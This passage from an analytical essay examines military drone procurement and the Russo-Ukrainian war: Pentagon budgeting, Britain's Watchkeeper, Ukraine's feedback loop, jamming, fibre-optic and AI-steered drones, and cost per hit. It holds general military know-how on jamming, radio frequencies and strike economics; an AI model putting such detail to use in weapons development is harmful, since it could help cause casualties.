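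His main example was enemy missiles, a much larger threat than quadcopters. The Pentagon had recognised in every official strategy since 2001 that missiles endangered American bases and carriers, but the Air Force and Navy still relied mostly on short-range fighters, which would have to fly from those bases and carriers. Seventeen years of warnings in the Pentagon's own strategies had changed little, so three pages on cheap drones in an advisory board's study were unlikely to do more.

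The budget schedule would also have delayed any response to the board's study, published in June 2016. By then Congress had the budget request for fiscal year 2017, and the services were preparing the one for 2018, so a general convinced by the study could hardly have expected new money before October 2017. He would also have needed a requirement, and would have had to persuade colleagues to give up part of their own budgets.

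Budgets do not always reflect what officials expect. Officials buy some weapons as insurance against unlikely wars, and Congress funds others to protect jobs, so a small budget for quadcopters does not prove that anyone thought them useless. But these motives do not easily explain the Army's plan of March 2023, which would have cut purchases by more than half in 2025, just as Ukraine was showing how many drones an army could use.

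### Watchkeeper

British officials turned a drone that already worked into one that was late and expensive. In 2007 they ordered Watchkeeper, a large reconnaissance drone based on the Israeli Hermes 450, which had been in service since 1998. Watchkeeper first flew in Britain in 2010 and received its military safety certificate in 2014, according to The Aviationist's *Watchkeeper Withdrawal Now Scheduled for March 2027* (2025). When it reached Afghanistan, it flew alongside Hermes 450s that Britain had leased.

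The 54 aircraft cost £1.35 billion, up from a first estimate of £800 million, according to UNITED24 Media. That works out to £25 million each with everything included. By 2018 five had crashed. Between 2018 and 2022 the fleet flew 1,191 hours, about 5% of what it would have flown at the Army's target of 6,000 hours a year.

The Army had expected to use Watchkeeper until 2042. In November 2024 the defence secretary, John Healey, announced its retirement, calling it a drone "which technology has overtaken". No replacement was ready, so the government extended its service to March 2027, at an expected cost of £95.7 million, Army Technology reported. The government has since chosen Tekever's AR5 drone, under a deal worth up to £400 million over ten years. The first order is for six, with up to 24 to be delivered by 2029, according to the UK Government.

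The replacement may have the same weakness. *Replacing Watchkeeper*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, criticised the plan before the AR5 was chosen. It cited a 2020 American assessment that drones of this class could not survive in contested airspace, and noted that the Houthis in Yemen had since shot down at least 15 Reapers.

Watchkeeper is better evidence of what happens when a buyer adapts a working product to its own requirements and then has to certify the result as an aircraft than of how officials treat cheap weapons, because it was never cheap. Thales, the manufacturer, said stricter British safety rules had added to the delay, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Watchkeepers* (2015). Thales had an interest in blaming the regulator, but its explanation is plausible because the drone weighs nearly half a tonne and would fly over British towns.

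### The case for the rules

Expensive failures give legislators good reason to want more checks on weapons programmes. Watchkeeper's predecessor, Phoenix, cost £345 million and failed to return from missions so often that soldiers called it "the Bugger Off". Scharre counted $25 billion that the Pentagon wasted on failed modernisation projects in the early 2000s, not including Future Combat Systems. But all that waste happened under a system already full of checks, and Scharre warned that reforms to prevent waste can slow purchasing further.

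The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the Pentagon should modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them, because weak testing could endanger soldiers and discourage them from using new weapons. This argument is persuasive for a drone with a warhead, which might explode in its operator's hands. It is a weaker reason to spend years testing a five-pound camera drone, especially if the tests do not prepare the drone for serious jamming.

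The ban on Chinese parts is the easiest requirement to defend. In December 2024 China imposed sanctions on many large drone manufacturers, and Beck reported supply disruptions at companies that equip American forces. Ukraine can risk using Chinese motors because it is not at war with China, but the United States has to plan for a war in which those deliveries stop. However, a ban does not create other suppliers, and the Pentagon ordered too few drones to give manufacturers much reason to invest. The Defense Innovation Board suggested tracing only the most critical parts, so that compliance would not raise the price of the whole drone.

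Planners also had more serious threats to worry about. In 2018 Scharre, the best-known advocate of swarms, described a simulated Chinese missile attack that destroyed more than 200 American aircraft on the ground. A quadcopter with a range of a few kilometres is almost useless against such an attack. He listed 27 priorities for investment, including bombers, submarines and armoured brigades. One was for swarming drones launched from aircraft, but none was for cheap attack drones for the infantry. It is hard to blame budget officials for not funding a weapon that even Scharre did not ask for.

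A huge early purchase would have been a mistake in any case. Beck told Congress that the Pentagon needed to update its drones within weeks or even days, or they might be obsolete before anyone built them. Most of a million quadcopters bought in 2018 would have been obsolete by 2022. Ordering a few thousand a year would have been more useful, because it would have kept factories open and let soldiers practice flying the drones and asking for changes.

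The defence therefore justifies the lack of a large stockpile and much of the high price, but not taking nine years to field a scouting quadcopter or planning to buy fewer of them after a year of watching Ukraine. The rules were also not the only obstacle. In March 2026 the Army ordered more than 2,500 Skydio drones for over $52 million and went from bid to award in under 72 hours, according to DroneXL (2026). It moved that fast partly because the model had already spent years in testing and approval. But the order was for more aircraft than the Army had planned in 2023 to buy over four years, and it went through a purchasing channel the Army had used before.

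## How Ukraine and Russia adapted during the war

Ukraine and Russia had not prepared for a war of cheap drones either, although both had flown small drones over eastern Ukraine since 2014. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy reports that Ukraine had only seven companies making drones in 2022 and that its army had no formal specialisation for drone operators. Russia had to buy long-range attack drones from Iran, along with the technology to make them.

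Ukraine's purchasing rules were no readier for FPV drones than America's. Even after the drones had spread along the front, the army could not buy them through official channels because they "had no name in military nomenclature", according to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Pentagon's particular habits, such as its preference for Reapers, therefore cannot explain the whole failure. The Ukrainian and Russian armies made much the same mistake despite eight years of experience on that front. But once the full-scale war began, both learned to change their drones every few weeks.

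### From a complaint at the front to a new drone

The loop starts when a soldier reports a problem. A pilot might tell an engineer in an encrypted chat that his video feed breaks up 300 metres from the target. CSIS interviewed more than 50 officials, officers and company founders, and found that Ukrainian units usually pass on such problems through personal contacts or at hackathons. They leave the solution to the engineers, and nobody has to write a detailed specification first.

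A company then builds a prototype with its own money, since the state does not fund early development. The company bears the loss if the drone fails, and the army usually sees only machines that already work. In the first months of the war, volunteers often paid for this work out of donations. Soldiers try the prototype in combat, where it is exposed to real jamming on its first flight.

If the drone does well, the defence ministry tests it and adds it to an approved list, from which almost 700 front-line units can order directly. They often buy a drone before its maker has finished refining it. The maker increases production while enemy engineers take apart the wrecks, work out which frequencies the drone uses and build something to stop it. The pilots notice more of their drones failing and go back to the engineer.

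| Change | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics and settings at the front | Changes every week | Molloy |
| First Ukrainian copy of Russia's fibre-optic drone | About a week | Molloy |
| Major change to a long-range drone | Four to six weeks | Molloy |
| FPV drone, from a need at the front to mass production | Two months | Researchers from RUSI, cited by CSIS |
| Basic purchase under the ordinary budget rules | One to two years | CSIS |

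Most of these times come from participants, who tend to remember the projects that worked. An average that included failed prototypes and companies that waited a year for an order would be longer, but nobody seems to have published one. Even so, the ordinary budget process was evidently several times too slow for a weapon that might stop working after two months.

### Radio, jamming, cable and software

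An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands and the other sending video back. Ukrainian volunteers generally get the credit for the first attacks with such drones, in 2022, and both armies were using them widely by 2023. Most of the drones at that time used two frequency bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz.

Both armies responded with small jammers on vehicles and in trenches, which drown out the pilot's commands with noise. Geometry helps the defender. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is on a truck 100 metres from it, then for the same transmitting power the jammer's signal reaches the drone

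(10,000 ÷ 100)² = 10,000 times as strong

The figure varies with terrain, but it explains why even a weak jammer can overpower the pilot's signal in the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight. Hills and trees also block that signal as the drone dives towards its target.

The easiest way to avoid jamming was to change frequency. By 2025, FPV drones were using frequencies from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200. A jammer can concentrate its power on two narrow bands, but covering the whole range takes many more jammers. Molloy reports that jamming coverage along the front still has gaps. Drone makers also switched from analogue video to digital links that hop between frequencies, because anyone with a portable receiver tuned to the right frequency could watch the analogue video and see where the drone was heading.

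Russia was the first to regularly use drones in combat that avoided jamming altogether. On 7 March 2024 Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, documented Russian FPV drones that unwound a hair-thin glass fibre behind them. The fibre carried commands and video over a link that jammers cannot interfere with. Ukrainians had a working copy a week later.

A Ukrainian company had built such a drone in 2022. One of Molloy's interviewees, who works there, said it gave up because 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At $2,000 a kilometre, a useful length of cable would have cost far more than the drone. Chinese factories later sold 50-kilometre spools for about $300, or $6 a kilometre. Ukraine had foreseen this weapon and built it two years early, but lacked a supplier of cheap cable. Ukraine copied the Russian drone in a week but took longer to absorb it, because Ukrainian production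 of the fibre only grew from nothing during 2024 and 2025.

ISW, an American research institute, reported in *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) that Russian fibre-optic drones could strike about seven kilometres behind the front in early spring 2025 and about 20 kilometres by that summer. They could also attack trucks under trees, where radio drones had lost their signal. By mid-2026, there were reports of fibre-optic drones reaching 40 to 50 kilometres.

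The cable's spool is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive. The fibre also snags on branches, so Russian pilots had to fly slowly through the woods of Kursk, where Ukrainian soldiers shot their drones down with shotguns. The price of spools has gone back up too. According to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, a 50-kilometre spool cost around $2,500 in spring 2026, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone cost as little as $350.

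Drones can also get around jamming by steering themselves for the last stretch of the flight. It is less clear who did this first, since both sides tried out target-tracking software before either could rely on it. Ukraine used it on a large scale on FPV drones from 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones from 2026, according to Trench Art, a website on military affairs. Jammers are little use against such a drone once it has locked on, so defenders have to hide, shoot it down or deceive it. In *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, an interview published by LB.ua in October 2026, Ukrainians were already discussing how well decoys fool the software.

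None of these methods of countering jamming replaced the earlier ones. Radio drones remain the cheapest, and some units send a fibre-optic drone ahead to destroy the jammer so that radio drones can follow. The order in which the methods arrived would also have surprised the American forecasters of 2016. Hammes expected artificial intelligence to defeat jamming. It is now doing so, but fibre-optic cables did it first, and armies had already been guiding missiles by wire for decades.

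### How Ukraine organised the loop

Volunteers' donations could not pay for millions of drones, so in 2023 Ukraine's government created a separate budget for drones from commercial companies, with its own purchasing rules and run by a different agency. The traditional arms industry kept its budget for tanks, missiles and artillery. CSIS found that by 2025 more than 165 billion hryvnias (roughly $4 billion), nearly a third of spending on weapons, went to commercial companies.

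With a separate budget, supporters of drones did not have to compete with every existing programme for money before they could buy anything. Supporters of cheap drones in the Pentagon never had that advantage. However, Ukraine's defence spending was also growing enormously, which makes it much easier to start new programmes without cutting existing ones.

Ukraine made a bolder change when it let units buy their own drones. American combat units have budgets for pay, operations and maintenance, but other offices buy their weapons. A Ukrainian brigade can use money from the state or a local council to buy drones that work despite the jamming on its stretch of front. It can also stop ordering a model that no longer works, and the manufacturer will notice much sooner than it would under a five-year contract.

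Brave1, a government programme launched in 2023, connects developers with the armed forces and runs an online market where units order equipment. Units also submit video of their attacks, officials award points for the hits they can verify, and the units spend the points on more equipment. This directs drones to the crews who use them best and gives the ministry a large record of which models work. According to Molloy, the Vampire, a heavy bomber drone that can carry 15 kilograms, was the most effective strike system of 2025 by that record.

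Points can also distort behaviour, because they favour results that a camera can confirm. One of Molloy's interviewees thought laying mines by drone was critical but neglected. If an enemy squad changes its route to avoid a mine, the crew that laid it has no hit to record, so officials have to award points for such work separately if they want enough of it.

In 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch, which Molloy calls the first in the world, and the armed forces created specialist posts for operating and supporting particular types of drone. Ordinary brigades kept their own drone companies. FPV drones had already spread through the army before the branch was created, so careers cannot explain how they caught on, even though the new branch would be the decisive step under Rosen's theory of innovation because it gives good pilots a career. Careers may help more with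 keeping experienced people and passing on what they know.

This freedom produced what Ukrainians call a "zoo of drones", hundreds of models with different parts, software and training. A brigade that flies twenty models can adapt quickly but has to find spare parts for all of them. Manufacturers have begun to standardise and to build drones from interchangeable modules.

### Millions of drones

Ukraine's output grew from a few thousand drones in 2022 to at least 4 million in 2025, and it has probably passed the 7 million planned for 2026. In July President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country was producing 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones in 2026, not counting bombers,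 fixed-wing drones or interceptors (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*).

These figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude. For 2025, Molloy gives 4.5 million FPV drones alone, more than some official totals for all drones, but she also reports that the armed forces used a little over 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.5 million a year. Training, stockpiles, defective drones and optimistic counting could explain some of the difference. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that the ministry's purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270%, rather than the 370% in the title, and it measures deliveries to one buyer, which can grow faster than production if the state takes over purchases from others.

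Some of the growth is in types of drone that hardly existed in 2023. A Ukrainian FPV drone first brought down a fixed-wing drone in February 2024, and in 2025 the country made 100,000 interceptor drones. Launches of long-range drones rose from 110 in January 2024 to about 7,000 in March 2026. By August Ukraine was making an average of 300 long-range drones a day and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

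### Russia's centralised path

The Russian state decides much more of what its industry develops and builds than the Ukrainian state does. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Zagorodnyuk (2026) contrasts this with Ukraine's hundreds of competing companies and volunteer groups, and judges each country ahead in some areas. He is a former Ukrainian defence minister and might be expected to favour Ukraine, which makes his judgement that Russia leads in some areas more convincing.

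Long-range attack drones are the strongest evidence for the Russian model. After buying Shaheds from Iran in 2022, Russia began making them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan about a thousand kilometres from the front. One design, one large site and steady orders from the state suit a weapon that a force wants in large numbers. Engineers then improved the drone's navigation, warhead and targeting. Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine over 13 and 14 May 2026. Ukraine started developing its own long-range drones from scratch in mid-2022 without a single, central programme, and in the Kyiv Independent's view this is why it lagged behind at first.

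Russia also did better with fibre-optic drones in 2024 and 2025. Once the drones had proved effective, it could order the cable in bulk from China and send them to the sectors that mattered most. Rubicon, a specialist formation that the defence ministry set up in 2024, led the effort. ISW describes Russian crews in 2025 using fibre-optic drones to destroy jammers before radio-controlled drones arrived. Other drones landed beside roads and waited for a vehicle to pass. Rob Lee, an American expert on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia had caught up with Ukraine for a while that year, though he doubted it had ever moved ahead.

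Russia's expansion of its drone forces then went badly. It enlarged Rubicon by lowering the unit's entry standards. When it moved drone units into a new, separate branch, many brigades lost the crews they had relied on for attack and defence. The branch tried to recruit students but reached only 16% of its target over four months, according to Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator. Educated young Russians had good reason to fear ending up in the assault infantry.

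Putiata is not neutral, but the problem he describes is plausible. A brigade that has to ask another organisation for drones will get them later, and the pilots will know less about the local terrain. Ukraine also created a separate branch, so the harm seems to come from taking drones away from the brigades rather than from having a branch.

Ukraine's decentralised model has been better at finding new weapons and fitting them to local conditions, while Russia's centralised one has been better at choosing a weapon that works and making it in large numbers. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, РБК-Україна reports, not far short of Firsov's estimate for Ukraine. Not all of Russia's setbacks came from central control. Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink satellite internet in February 2026, which hurt Russian drone operations regardless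 of how Russia organised them, and the jump in cable prices hurt Russia more because it had invested more in cable. Each country has also borrowed from the other. Ukraine's ministry is standardising and buying more centrally, and Russian factories are copying Ukrainian designs.

### How much is really autonomous

A person still chooses the target in nearly all drone attacks and does nearly all the flying in most of them. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that even drones with machine learning needed an operator to identify targets and people to retrain the software for new conditions. Self-steering has since become much more common, but software has taken over few of the decisions.

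NPR watched a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, one of the leading Ukrainian models, for *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), published in late October. The pilot selected a moving car, and once the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Its small onboard computer runs software trained on hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. The software can take over for the last 500 metres, about half a minute at 60 kilometres an hour.

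Dozens of Ukrainian units use this model. More than 200 Ukrainian companies are working on drones with AI, and units could choose from 46 such products on the Brave1 market in August 2026, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). The ministry aims to put machine vision on every drone at the front, so evidently many still lack it. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of attacks in which software steers the final approach.

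Software has also partly taken over navigation. Some drones compare the ground below with stored images to find their way when the enemy jams satellite signals. Russia's Chernika-2 reportedly uses this method to reach a target that a person chose before launch, up to 100 kilometres away. On longer flights, this may matter more than steering over the last 500 metres, because a drone that loses its position won't get close enough to the target to begin that final approach.

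A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the present stage "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Software tracks a target, helps navigate or guides the final dive, but a person connects these tasks. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise found that such systems do not usually find, select and attack targets on their own.

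Steering a drone towards a target and choosing the target may differ less in engineering than in law. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company behind the Lupynis, told NPR that image recognition can be used for both. His staff say that people choose their drones' targets. The defence ministry's AI centre, opened in March 2026, also follows a "human in the loop" approach, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026). But Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Jamming gives both armies a reason to let drones choose targets, because a drone that cannot reach its pilot can only attack a new target if it picks one itself.

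The main reason to hold back on autonomous weapons is that they make mistakes. A camera that recognises a tank in an open field may miss one under netting or lock onto a wooden copy, and telling a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one is much harder than telling a truck from a tree. Russia is also limited by its reliance on foreign hardware. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components from captured or wrecked Russian drones and found that American companies had supplied 57% of the processors. Russia has so far kept getting them despite sanctions, probably because most are ordinary commercial parts.

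### What an army at peace could copy

Budgets, purchasing rules, technology and the danger to the country all changed at once during Ukraine's mobilisation, so nobody can measure how much the reforms contributed by themselves. The mobilisation was therefore not a "controlled experiment in modern defense acquisition", which is how CSIS says recent research treats it.

Russia organised its drone effort very differently from Ukraine and still adapted within weeks or months, which suggests that the war itself caused much of the speed. The comparison is imperfect because the two armies constantly copied each other, but the order of events in Ukraine also points to the war. Volunteers and soldiers were already improvising drones in 2022, before the separate budget existed. The war started this cycle of adaptation, and the 2023 reforms then helped it grow from thousands of drones to millions.

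A shortage of shells pushed Ukrainian commanders towards drones, and the invasion also drew money and engineers into defence. Ukraine spent 34% of its national income on defence in 2024, and engineers who had been making consumer gadgets moved into weapons. Azhnyuk's previous company, for example, made cameras that throw treats to pets.

War also made failure acceptable. If three out of five cheap drones crash, a unit short of artillery may still be glad to have the other two. In peacetime, the same crashes would look like waste, and an improvised warhead that killed a trainee would lead to an inquiry and probably halt the programme. That caution is mostly right, since fielding a weapon a month sooner matters much less when nobody is attacking.

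Fast feedback is easier to imitate, at least in part. An army can jam its own drones in training, change the frequencies without warning and let pilots talk directly to the manufacturer. One of Molloy's interviewees advised Australia to give such drones to the side that plays the enemy in exercises, much as the Defense Science Board had advised the Pentagon. This would reveal which drones get lost as soon as they are jammed, though not what a real opponent would invent.

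A ministry could make the administrative changes in peacetime. It could set aside a budget for cheap drones, let brigades spend part of it on models from an approved list, and tell companies what problems to solve without dictating designs. Getting companies to pay for their own prototypes would be harder. Ukrainian companies risk their own money because a successful drone can bring large orders within months. An army that buys a few hundred drones a year would have to promise bigger orders or pay for the prototypes itself.

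## How much cheap drones have changed the fighting

Armies that neglected cheap drones made a serious mistake only if they matter as much as their admirers think. In Ukraine, drones probably cause most of the losses on both sides, and they have made it very dangerous to gather troops or vehicles near the front. But they have not replaced artillery, armour or infantry. The evidence behind the best-known figures about them is also weaker than it looks.

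### What drones hit

The most quoted estimates come from Watling and Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a RUSI report of February 2025. They estimate that tactical drones, which units fly at or near the front, accounted for 60 to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Yet 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill, and most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Both estimates can be true because Ukraine flies so many drones, about 10,000 a day according to an essay for the Hoover Institution. Even if only a fifth reached their targets, there would be 2,000 hits a day.

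Watling and Reynolds describe their report as field notes, not an academic study. They visited five brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and presumably relied heavily on what Ukrainian officers told them. Drone crews also get credit more easily than gunners, because they film their own attacks to earn points, while a gunner may never see where a shell landed.

Some of that credit belongs to other weapons. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during his six months on a Ukrainian FPV team. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that the vast majority of the team's flights were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit. It is also easy to mistake damaged guns for destroyed ones. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports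 that Ukrainian analysts think drones have destroyed only about half as many Russian guns as public claims suggest, because Russian crews recover and repair many of the guns that are hit.

Figures for the drones' share of casualties are higher and harder to trace. Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) cites a French study that put the share at less than 10% in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025. Zagorodnyuk writes that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's personnel and cause over 80% of enemy casualties, but gives no source. Molloy, in a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, repeats both the 60 to 70% figure and a casualty figure of about 80%, and calls the evidence "unambiguous". Several of these citations may go back to a single estimate.

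A partial check comes from a hospital near Pokrovsk, which attributed 70% of the injuries it treated to FPV attacks, according to a second-hand account from the Institute for the Study of War. That figure leaves out everyone who died before reaching a hospital, but it comes from the side being attacked, which earns no points for reporting drone hits.

Even an accurate figure for drones' share of casualties would not show how much deadlier the war has become. Early in the full-scale invasion, artillery inflicted about 80% of casualties, according to Euromaidan Press. If drones cause 10 casualties a day and all other weapons cause 90, the drones' share is 10%. If a shell shortage then cuts the 90 to 10, the drones' share rises to 50%, even though they cause no more casualties than before. Ukraine was short of shells, so some of the rise in the drones' share must have come from the shortage.

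On the other hand, the share excludes harm that drones cause indirectly. The chief doctor of a military hospital in Kharkiv told Reuters that the threat to vehicles had raised the average evacuation time to more than three days. A soldier who dies of a shrapnel wound because no ambulance could reach him may be recorded as an artillery casualty.

### What a hit costs

If a drone costs *c* dollars and a fraction *p* of flights end in a hit, the average cost of a hit is *c* ÷ *p*. Jajcay put the materiel for one flight at about $500. On his team, 43% of flights hit the intended target and exploded properly, so a hit cost

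500 ÷ 0.43 ≈ $1,160

At Watling and Reynolds's failure rates, only 20 to 40% of drones reach their targets, and each hit costs between $1,250 and $2,500. Jajcay's success rate also falls to between 20 and 30% if it includes missions his team had to decline, but a drone that isn't launched can usually be used later. Faulty drones do add to the cost. About a quarter of his team's drones could not take off, and if all of those were a total loss, a hit would cost about $1,550.

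Howitzers are much more expensive by this measure. RUSI reports that 8 to 10 artillery rounds are generally enough to destroy a soft target (one that fragments can wreck). If a Western 155 mm shell costs $3,000, those rounds cost $24,000 to $30,000, or roughly 10 to 25 times as much as a drone hit. A shell would have to cost about $300 or less for howitzers to match drones on cost.

Mortars may be cheaper than drones, however. A mortar shell costs less than $100, so an FPV drone saves money only if a mortar crew would need more than about a dozen shells for the same result. Jajcay says a good mortar crew can put rounds on a target in under five minutes, while his drone team took about 15. He could not remember hitting anything beyond mortar range. He does not say how many shells a hit takes, and hitting a moving truck could take many.

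Whether FPV drones are better value than guided missiles depends on the target. Davis, a US Army colonel, writes in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) that a Javelin, the Army's shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeded, the same money would buy 13 hits. But RUSI found that armour with suitable added protection can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits with damage that crews can repair. Against such a tank, 13 hits might achieve no more than one good missile.

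All these figures leave out the wages, vehicles and radio relays needed to fly drones, and the gun barrels worn out by firing shells. They also assume an army can buy whichever weapon is cheaper, but Ukraine often could not get shells at any price.

### When jamming improves

Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the flights by Jajcay's team. Of the other 69%, about 62% succeeded (0.43 ÷ 0.69). If that 62% rate holds as jamming changes, a hit costs $500 ÷ (0.62 × the share of flights that escape jamming).

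| Flights lost to jamming | Cost per hit |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| 31% | $1,160 |
| 60% | $2,000 |
| 80% | $4,000 |
| 95% | $16,000 |

Jamming would have to stop about 97% of flights before howitzer shells became cheaper than drones. Commanders would probably give up on radio-controlled drones well before that, because pilots and time are scarce too. Jajcay found that flying was effectively impossible when jammers were on, so a mortar was often the only option.

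Fibre-optic drones limit how far jamming can raise the cost of each hit. Jajcay put the price of one with ten kilometres of cable at about twice that of a radio drone. If it succeeded as often as unjammed radio drones, each hit would cost about $1,600 however heavy the jamming. It would be cheaper per hit than a radio drone once jammers stopped more than half of the radio drones. More expensive cable raises that $1,600 limit, and software that steers the drone over the last stretch of its flight may lower it. Better jamming therefore makes drones more expensive to use, but it is unlikely to make them useless unless it also works against whatever pilots switch to next.

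### The case for a revolution

Zagorodnyuk argues that the war is a revolution in military affairs. He counts a change as a revolution only if forces that stick to established doctrine become unable to compete, not just less efficient. He thinks railways and the telegraph don't qualify, because they transformed supply and command but did not change the basic logic of battle.

He starts from "affordable precise mass", large numbers of cheap weapons that can each hit a chosen target. After the Gulf War of 1991, Western forces bought accuracy instead of volume and ended up with small stocks of expensive weapons. Now an army can have both. The cost of an FPV hit supports this premise at short range, but the savings are less clear at long range. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that, according to what Ukrainian officers told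 RUSI, about 10 drones arrive when they send 100 to 150 at a well-defended site in Russia. At $20,000 to $80,000 per drone, that works out to between $200,000 and $1.2 million for each one that arrives. Undefended sites are far cheaper to hit, and Ukraine looks for them.

Zagorodnyuk's next premise is that control of the air has split into layers, so a force whose jets control the sky at 10,000 metres may still be unable to stop quadcopters at 100. Western armies expect their fighters to clear the sky so that ground troops can move freely. The premise is plausible but untested in Ukraine, where neither side has controlled the upper layer. An air force that flew freely over the front could weaken the drone threat by bombing drone workshops, relay masts and the dugouts where drone pilots sit.

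Zagorodnyuk also argues that constant observation has made large-scale manoeuvre extremely difficult, and this is the best-supported part of his case. Ukraine's Delta system combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensors and soldiers' reports in one shared picture, and units can fire on a target within minutes of finding it, sometimes seconds. An attacker who masses troops therefore loses many of them before making contact. RUSI agrees that observation has changed the war more than anything else. It reports that Ukrainian surveillance detected 470 Russian tanks on the southern axis alone in May 2023, but only 23 within 70 kilometres of the entire front between 1 and 24 August 2025. Russia had already lost many tanks by then, which must explain some of the drop, and it has since used more again in deliberate attacks.

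His last main premise is that rapid adaptation has become part of combat power, which fits the way both armies have changed their drones every few weeks. He is cautious about autonomy, which his argument does not depend on.

Together, the premises show that older methods of attack have often failed in Ukraine. To conclude that drones have revolutionized warfare in general, Zagorodnyuk also has to show that drones caused these failures and that better-supplied armies would fail too. He argues that drone methods matter to NATO as well and that the alliance has no clear answer to them, but NATO has not fought a war that could settle the question.

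### The case for continuity

The political scientist Stephen Biddle thinks the war in Ukraine looks much like earlier ones. In "Back in the Trenches", a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, he argued that new weapons have made it more dangerous for troops to be exposed, but that armies have known how to reduce that danger since 1917 and 1918, through cover, dispersal, suppressing fire and close cooperation between infantry, armour and artillery. Heavy losses are not new either. Britain began the Battle of Amiens in August 1918 with more than 400 tanks and had six fit to fight by the fifth day, though many of the others had broken down.

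Biddle's better argument is that results have varied widely within this war. Ukraine broke through thin Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022, then failed against deep, prepared defences in the summer of 2023. The depth of the defences changed more between those battles than the available technology did. However, Biddle wrote before Ukraine greatly expanded its drone force in 2024. His evidence from 2022 and 2023 does not cover the belt about 30 kilometres deep where, according to RUSI, Ukraine can now systematically attack Russian forces.

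Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, borrow a historian's remark that the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry, and argue that drones dominate because the armies facing them attack badly. RUSI found some support for this in a few of Ukraine's better units, which spend five to ten days on an attack. They scout the sector, cut off its supplies, wear down the defenders and pin them with drones. Then they assault with jamming, artillery, armour and infantry, in bad weather if possible.

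Ukrainian officers put losses in successful attacks of this kind at 5 to 10%, compared with up to 50% in unsuccessful assaults without these methods. This comparison makes the methods look better than they are, because it sets successful attacks against failed ones. It still shows that armour and artillery can take ground, and that drones make some older weapons more useful. Artillery matters most when the attackers' own jamming has grounded their drones.

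Calcara and colleagues, who studied larger drones in earlier wars, describe air warfare as a lasting contest between hiding and finding. When one side improves its sensors, the other improves its camouflage, dispersal or jamming, and the side more skilled at both hiding and finding has the advantage. The same contest occurs with small drones. Russian soldiers infiltrate in groups of two to five, holding thermal sheeting away from their bodies so that it does not warm up and reveal them. Ukrainian gunners dig their howitzers into tree lines and fire no more than about ten rounds before stopping.

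This is a good reason to doubt that finders have a permanent advantage over hiders, but a weaker reason to think that little has changed, because units now have to give up so much to hide. A battalion that survives by splitting into groups of three can no longer do most of what a battalion is for.

Sceptics also point out that drones have not won the war. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026) describes 2024 as a year of inconclusive attacks and minimal gains despite enormous losses. The Hoover essay calls drones a tool of denial, since they can stop an enemy from using ground but cannot occupy it. Both observations are right, but they don't contradict Zagorodnyuk. He thinks the change favours defenders for now, and a weapon that favours defenders should produce deadlock. Machine guns and heavy artillery also changed warfare a great deal without bringing quick victories in 1915.

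### Massing and scattering

Davis tries to explain the deadlock with two old models of attrition. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester studied battles in which everyone can aim at everyone else. The larger side does more damage and spreads the damage it suffers over more people, so its strength grows with the square of its numbers. Under Lanchester's law, an army half the size needs soldiers four times as effective to draw level, which gives commanders a reason to mass their forces.

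Missiles work differently because they arrive in a burst and the defender can shoot some of them down. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, proposed a formula for ships that is simple enough to use on trucks:

units lost = (*aA* − *dB*) ÷ *s*

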